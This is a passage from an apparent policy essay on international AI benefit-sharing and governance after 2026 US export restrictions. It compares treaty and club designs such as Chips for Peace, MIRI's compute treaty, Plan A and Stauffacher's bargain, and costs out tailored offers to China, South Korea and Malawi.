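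Foreign users also had little legal protection. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as an unprecedented use of export law, because it covered people who merely used a model. An essay in the Harvard Law Review argues that the law fits the case poorly. It notes that in May 2025 the Trump administration rescinded a Biden-era rule that would have created a control category for model weights. A court might well have struck down the order. But a case could easily take longer than 18 days, and a hospital needs its software in the meantime.

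There was another restriction that month. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to government-vetted organisations, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). An executive order of 2 June had set up a review of up to 30 days before release, and stated that it created no mandatory licence, as HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) explains. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the arrangement "voluntary" in name only. By October the government had still not published the rules. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) notes that outsiders could not tell whether the rules stop companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

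On 25 June, while the two Anthropic models were still switched off, American officials announced an expansion of Pax Silica, a US-led partnership for securing AI supply chains. They spoke of a shared international commitment on the future of AI (Combs, 2026, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*), but the partners had just seen from the shutdown that the United States had committed itself to little.

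Some of this unpredictability may come from the habits of one administration, but Lawfare argues that the deeper cause is a conflict between security and sales. Export controls now cost American companies billions of dollars in lost sales, and the United States relies on those companies for its lead in AI. Administrations therefore tighten the controls when they worry about security and loosen them when companies complain. If Lawfare is right, a different president would not make access to American AI much more predictable.

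War on the Rocks, an online defence journal, argues that every unpredictable pause pushes governments and companies towards a rival's technology. This is plausible, but the rise of Chinese models on OpenRouter began long before June, and price explains much of it. But the free alternatives have improved since June. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out less than five months after the order and, by Raschka's figures, scores higher than Fable 5 did, so a country that had lost access to Fable 5 for good could by now have downloaded a better model.

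### What would make a promise harder to break?

A promise is more convincing when breaking it is slow, expensive or impossible. Each way of achieving this works by taking some power away from the giver, so the giver has to decide how much it can safely give up.

Congress could vote money for several years at once, as it did in 2003 for Project BioShield. It set aside $5.6 billion over ten years to buy medicines against biological and other attacks. This was meant to assure drug companies that they would have a buyer when their products were ready. The promise was strong, but later Congresses still moved some of the money to other uses. With a similar fund for AI access, the United States would lose its yearly chance to threaten a cut, though it could keep some control by releasing the money in instalments. Money alone would not have helped anyone in June 2026, because subscribers cannot use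 a model that is off, even if they have paid in advance.

A continuity clause addresses that problem by having the provider promise to keep a service running for a fixed period, or to give notice before ending it. But a company cannot promise to disobey its own government, so a useful clause would need the US government's signature as well as Anthropic's or OpenAI's. It would also create a security risk. If someone found a way to make a model help with attacks on banks, a clause requiring six months' notice would keep the flawed model running for that long.

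A narrower clause would avoid most of this danger. The United States could reserve the right to withdraw any particular model immediately, but promise that hospitals and other public services would have a replacement no more than, say, a year older. This promise would barely have restricted the June order, which left the older models alone. The United States could no longer threaten a complete shutdown, but it could hardly carry out that threat against an ally anyway.

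Compute on the recipient's own soil is harder to take back. If Washington cut Qatar off from American models, QAI could load Kimi K3.1 Pro or Ergo onto its share of the chips. The security risk is that others could use the chips too. A Chinese company, for example, might rent them over the internet without having to smuggle them out of Qatar, so the deal has rules on remote access and customer checks. American companies will run two-thirds of the chips and can watch for misuse. For the remaining third, the Commerce Department depends on inspections and Qatar's cooperation.

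Shipping the chips gradually lets the United States keep some leverage. If it shipped the 300,000 chips evenly over about 25 months, or 12,000 a month, it could respond to a breach by delaying three months of shipments, or 36,000 chips, without affecting those already in use. Its leverage would shrink as the deliveries neared their end, though Qatar would eventually want newer chips.

Shares in AI companies would give a country an income instead of a service. They would pose little security risk to the giver if they carried no votes and no access to technical secrets. But they would not fully protect the country against withdrawal, because an order barring foreign customers would also hurt the company's profits. The country could lose the service and part of its investment at the same time. Shares in a wide range of companies, including chipmakers and data-centre owners, would be safer. The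 giver would still keep some leverage, because a government can freeze foreign assets within its reach, as Western governments did with about $300 billion of Russia's central-bank reserves in 2022.

Downloadable weights are the hardest form of access to withdraw, at least for the version a country already has. They also require the giver to give up the most control, because the leader cannot share a model this way with Malawi without also sharing it with China. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after a developer publishes a model's weights, but only at certain chokepoints, most obviously advanced chips.

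If the United States published a model no stronger than Kimi K3.1 Pro, rivals would gain little, and Malawi would have an American model that no later order could switch off. Washington has so far left this option open; according to Mozilla, it debated a ban on open-weight models in the summer of 2026 and decided against one. But such a model would also add little to what countries can already get from China for free. To offer more, the United States would have to publish a model closer to the frontier, or supply the chips and electricity to run the models that are already free.

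## Which proposed designs best fit the evidence?

No published design fits all the evidence. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" comes closest for capable middle powers and importing countries, because it lets recipients choose their benefits and offers training as well as technology. China is harder to accommodate, because the plans that offer it enough to interest it would also give up much of the American lead.

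### Clubs led by the United States

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a club with the United States and its democratic allies at its core. Most other states could join if they accepted the same commitments. Members would hold frontier AI developers to common safety standards and coordinate export controls, so that outsiders could not build or obtain dangerous systems. The members that gained most from AI would also have to share the benefits, especially with members in the developing world.

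Recipients could choose from subsidised access to models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity, training and cash. Inspectors from a central body would check compliance, and members would also review one another, as countries do in the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. The club could expel a member that broke the rules, cutting it off from frontier chips and models.

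In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield proposes dividing similar work among separate institutions. An International AI Agency would write safety standards, check that countries followed them and promote access to AI. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would refuse to export large numbers of the best AI chips to any country that failed the agency's checks. The United States, its allies and leading companies would train frontier models together, in a partnership that Belfield compares with the F-35 fighter programme. Allies helped pay for the F-35, and their contributions affected how much technology they received and how soon.

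Belfield's monitoring would begin with a registry of advanced chips, each with its own identity number. Later, auditors would make random checks and estimate a chip's location from how long it took to answer a signal. These chips make up fewer than 1 in 400,000 of all chips, so the rules would not affect ordinary computing.

The *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* is closer to a set of tools than a binding agreement, and it pays more attention to what developing countries need before they can use AI well. A companion set of recommendations from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests using India's public supercomputers as a hub that would hand out compute credits, host models in many languages and train government teams from partner countries. Countries would form coalitions around shared needs, such as computing or a reliable power grid. They would commit to open-weight models, representative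 data and responsible licences in a summit declaration. The recommendations include no inspectors or penalties, so countries could easily join without doing anything.

### Treaties that limit AI development

Other recent proposals put restraint first. The strictest is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause a catastrophe. The agreement would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 needed. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

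The United States and China would run the treaty through a council in which each had a veto, and other countries would join later. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), penalties would range from closer monitoring to sanctions and, as a last resort, targeted cyber or military attacks. The benefits would be modest. Countries could keep using existing AI for safe purposes, and Scher and colleagues suggest attracting new members with security and access to AI infrastructure.

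*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, proposes sharing much more. Under its "Plan A", the United States and China would jointly slow AI development, delaying superintelligence until 2040. Buteau, in *AI 2040 is a governance plan, not a forecast*, explains that the plan would make AI research transparent and let many companies and countries catch up to near the frontier. In return, they would accept a regime in which no country could safely use a large data centre for a dash to superintelligence.

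Under the plan described in *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), the two powers would track 98.5% of AI chips through audited sites. AI would advance quickly in the early 2030s, then pause mid-decade at the level of a human genius while researchers worked on keeping it under control. The plan needs verification technology that would take one or two years to develop. It also assumes that people won't be able to build untrackable computing power for about ten years.

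*Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026) proposes the most explicit trade of access for restraint. Stauffacher models it on the financial reforms after 2008, when governments agreed on common rules for banks whose failure would endanger the whole system and left most other banking rules to each country. His binding rules would likewise cover only extreme risks, such as loss of control or the use of AI to make biological weapons. They would apply to models that were far more capable than earlier ones and were trained with at least 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ calculations. That compute threshold is 100 to 1,000 times higher than the level at which MIRI would ban training.

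In return, countries would get shared regional computing centres, help adapting open models, and publicly funded models like Switzerland's Apertus, whose developers published its weights, data and training methods. A UN scientific panel would review the threshold regularly. Stauffacher says much more about where to set the threshold than about how to catch or punish a country that cheats.

Many governments would probably insist on a trade like this. The Future of Life Institute's *Global Governance of AI* predicts that many countries outside the frontier will take part only if they get a share of the benefits. A vague promise may not satisfy them. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an earlier draft, asked its members only to "collaborate in good-faith" on distributing benefits. Stauffacher warns that many developing countries feel let down by a similar promise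 in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and argues that access must be "real, funded, and early".

### How the designs compare

The table judges each design by five questions that follow from the race models and the Marshall Plan record. The answers are rough judgements.

| Design | Does it lower the recipient's gain from racing? | Does it transfer know-how? | Do recipients help allocate it? | Can it survive a change of government? | What does it offer China? |
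|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for Peace | Yes, for middle powers | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | Possibly membership |
| Belfield's institutions | Yes, for allies | Some | They are consulted | Partly, if members hold copies of the models | Reassurance, and a possible route to chips |
| Oxford Martin framework | Little | Yes | Yes | Partly, since skills and open models remain | Little |
| MIRI's treaty | Yes, mainly through penalties | No, it restricts research | Only the US and China at first | The limits might, the benefits might not | Equal control |
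| Plan A | Yes, if verification works | Yes, including how to build frontier AI | Mainly the US and China | Doubtful | A place near the frontier |
| Stauffacher's bargain | Somewhat | Yes | Yes, through the UN | Partly, since open models remain | The same rules as everyone else |

Chips for Peace and Belfield's institutions both reward countries for staying in and stop supplying chips to those that leave. O'Keefe warns that a country might leave and keep the compute and model weights it had received. Belfield replies that advanced chips soon go out of date. He thinks training runs could grow 10,000-fold between GPT-4 in 2022 and 2030, or about threefold a year. At that rate, a country that left with enough chips for the largest training run would have about a third of what the largest run required after one year and a tenth after two.

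This would be a serious loss for South Korea's AI developers. It would matter less to China, which has kept its models within months of the frontier despite years of chip controls. Better algorithms also let a country do more with old chips.

MIRI's treaty relies more on punishment. So does *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, which proposes penalties that rise from tighter export controls to complete economic isolation. The Battle Act shows why such threats are weak, since American presidents would not cut off aid to allies over a few million dollars of forbidden trade. A coalition of middle powers would find it even harder to isolate the United States, which is one of their largest customers and protects many of them.

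The designs also differ in the kind of know-how they share. O'Keefe and Stauffacher would mostly teach people to use AI. Stauffacher also wants to let researchers hold grants at universities in their own countries so that fewer leave. His proposed exchanges between developing countries are the closest these plans come to the productivity missions, but he mentions them only in passing. Plan A would share know-how for building frontier AI, which is more valuable to a rival and much more dangerous if the agreement fails.

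O'Keefe gives recipients the most say over their benefits. He wants them "in the driver's seat" when the club decides what to offer, and involved in designing the whole agreement from the start. But he does not explain how they would divide a limited supply of compute, the kind of question that caused quarrels in the OEEC. Belfield considers consensus, majority voting and votes weighted by contributions, then concludes that the United States would probably make the decisions and consult its partners. Decisions would be quicker under his arrangement, but partners would have less reason to defend it when the United States made an unpopular choice.

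None of these designs fully protects recipients from a new government in Washington. Under MIRI's treaty, a country must give twelve months' notice before leaving, and the others can use that time to make sure it keeps no means of building superintelligence. The notice period helps preserve the restraint on superintelligence, but it doesn't protect other countries' access to the benefits. In Belfield's partnership, the main data centres would be in the United States, guarded by American security agencies. Washington could therefore stop the central service as abruptly as it stopped Anthropic's in June 2026, although licensed copies of models in other countries could keep running.

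*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a stronger safeguard, in which members hold digital keys to one another's AI infrastructure. Any member could halt AI development by withholding its key. A new president could not then restart a race in secret, but could use their country's key to pressure other members in an unrelated dispute.

Most proposals for limiting AI also expect the limits to end eventually, because permanent limits would sacrifice too many benefits. But if everyone knows the end date, each side has a reason to prepare beforehand for a race. Ending the limits once developers pass agreed safety tests would make that date harder to predict.

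### What 1% of AI spending would buy

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan up to about $740 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026). One percent of that, split equally among three economies of $100 billion each, would give each $2.47 billion, or almost 2.5% of its output. Marshall aid was worth roughly the same share of its recipients' output in an average year.

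Nobody has proposed this exact transfer. The 1%, the three economies and the budget below are assumptions chosen to show the scale. One of the three countries might spend its $2.47 billion as follows:

| Use | Share | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity and internet connections | 50% | $1.23 billion |
| Compute | 30% | $740 million |
| Local data, adapting models and security | 15% | $370 million |
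| Productivity missions | 5% | $123 million |

The smallest item, $123 million, would pay for about 1,500 managers to go abroad at $80,000 each, the higher estimate of the cost per visitor on the original missions. That is nearly three times the number of Italian firms that received management training.

The compute budget would raise security problems. At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, $740 million would buy about 24,000 H100 chips, not counting the building to house them. MIRI's proposed treaty would require monitoring for any group of more than 16 such chips. Renting most of the compute would be safer for the donor but less secure for the recipient.

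If the money worked as well as De Long and Eichengreen think Marshall aid did, a year of funding would raise each country's output by about 0.4%, or roughly $400 million a year. The gain would probably be smaller where institutions are weaker.

The same $7.4 billion would be spread more thinly across all low-income countries. If they have 700 million people who produce an average of $800 each, their combined output is $560 billion, and the transfer would be worth 1.3% of that, or about $11 per person. Matching the Marshall ratio in all of them would cost $14 billion a year, or 1.9% of the four companies' spending, and $56 billion over four years.

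A programme could also start with a few small countries. If Malawi's output is about $12 billion, matching the Marshall ratio there would cost $300 million a year.

These sums are small compared with what the companies are spending, but somebody would still have to pay them. Capital spending is not profit, and a company's shareholders would ask why it should give 1% away. A government could levy the 1% as a tax, but it would then have to defend sending the revenue abroad every year. O'Keefe notes that arms-control bodies have often struggled to raise enough money from their members.

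### An offer to a rival

Neither cash on this scale nor older American models would persuade China to stop competing for frontier AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) imagines an American company building AI that can do almost all remote work. In this scenario, China threatens war, and the United States agrees to slow down and let China verify the slowdown. China might also receive the previous generation of models or some direct economic benefit. But China's own models are now so close to the frontier that a previous-generation American model might add nothing.

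Because advanced chips would be both the most tempting offer and the most dangerous, a deal would have to proceed in stages:

1. The two countries share safety research, accident reports and testing methods, without waiting for a wider agreement.
2. They agree on limits for their largest training runs, and each verifies that the other is keeping to them.
3. While the limits hold, China receives advanced chips in instalments and keeps them at monitored sites.

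Belfield describes a technology that could make the last stage safer by letting the chips start a large training run only after every party had approved it with a digital signature. If the United States accepted the same control over its own largest runs, China would have more reason to see the deal as mutual. The two countries would also exchange something new at each stage, which race models suggest is easier to sustain than a single payment.

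The offer also includes growth over time. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, supporters of Plan A think output could double every year even during the slowdown. If they are right, both countries would have a great deal to lose by breaking the agreement.

LawAI, a legal research institute, has published a bolder proposal for the United States and China to jointly run the world's best AI laboratory and obtain transformative AI at the same time. Belfield rejects a joint project as neither feasible nor desirable, because frontier AI has military uses and the risk of espionage would be very high. Joint testing would be a more realistic start, since each side could keep its own models and training methods.

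The strongest objection to the offer is political. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that the terms that would attract China to Plan A, such as access to algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones Washington is least likely to accept. A deal that preserved a decisive American advantage would look to Beijing like "technologically enforced containment". Offering chips instead of algorithms has the same problem, because Washington has spent years trying to keep those chips out of China.

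The objection is convincing for now. A shared danger can widen the range of deals both governments would accept, as in the worked bargain, but only if both believe the danger is real. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist. The first stage of the offer needs much less political will than the others, and it would give both countries some practice in checking each other's claims.

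### An offer to a capable middle power

A country like South Korea needs to know that it will still have good AI if it does not build its own frontier models. The best offer would combine Belfield's licensed copies with the influence that O'Keefe wants recipients to have. South Korea would receive a near-frontier model to run in secure data centres at home, a promise of regular replacements, and a vote on how members of the allied project divide compute and test models. In return, it would protect the model from theft, help enforce chip controls and do its largest training runs only within the project.

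The promise of replacements should be legally binding. ECFR also recommends small, efficient models, which a hospital could run on its own machines if the central service stopped.

Joining a common project also has advantages over negotiating alone. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* argues that an international project is more likely than an American one to lead to a formal agreement on sharing benefits. The partners could settle the terms before they contributed money or chips, while the United States still needed something from them.

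The strongest objection to the offer is that their bargaining power may not last. Suppose South Korea gives up its frontier programme and supplies memory chips to the American project. If that project eventually builds AI that can design and run chip factories, the United States may no longer need South Korea. South Korea could still use the model it had licensed, but it would have little power to demand the next one.

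Forethought's *How can the middle powers avoid getting* advises middle powers to keep as much economic and military leverage as they can while AI improves. It says siding with China is their only credible alternative if the United States denies them access. Belfield suggests that the allies could instead build their own project with Dutch and East Asian chip technology, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap energy from Canada, France and Scandinavia. But he considers this very much a second-best option, partly because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan depend on American protection.

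South Korea's safest course is to exchange its chips for models continuously, without ever handing over its whole contribution in advance. It should also keep enough engineers and compute to run and adapt open-weight models. These precautions would make the deal easier to trust but would not protect South Korea against a sudden leap in American AI. If its government expects such a leap soon, it has good reason to seek more control over the joint project, which would amount to power sharing.

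### An offer to an importing country

Malawi's package should begin with electricity, internet connections and training. It could add an open model adapted to local languages, time at a regional computing centre, and missions for clinic managers. Donors could also pay for Malawian officials to help set international AI standards. Malawi would have to keep shared equipment secure and account for the money, but would not need to promise anything about frontier AI.

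Stauffacher recommends financing energy, computing and skills together, and gives a security reason for regional computing centres. In June 2026, attacks on data centres in the Gulf disrupted banking, payments and transport in neighbouring countries that had no part in the conflict. A regional centre in southern Africa could also be attacked, but keeping some services there would make Malawi less dependent on data centres in a distant war zone.

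The strongest objection is that AI may be the wrong thing to buy. Ho and colleagues warned in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that the obstacles to benefiting from AI "run much deeper than access alone". They doubted that an international body set up to share AI would promote development effectively. A donor with $300 million for Malawi might do more good with vaccines, fertiliser or cash for poor households.

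Spending half the money on power and connections partly answers this, since people can use both without AI. The rest should have to compete with other kinds of aid. O'Keefe's list of benefits includes cash, and a donor could let Malawi exchange any compute credits it did not want for cash of equal value. If the government then chose power lines over chatbots, the money would still be useful. An AI company might be less willing to pay for that than for new customers, so the programme would be safer with public funding.
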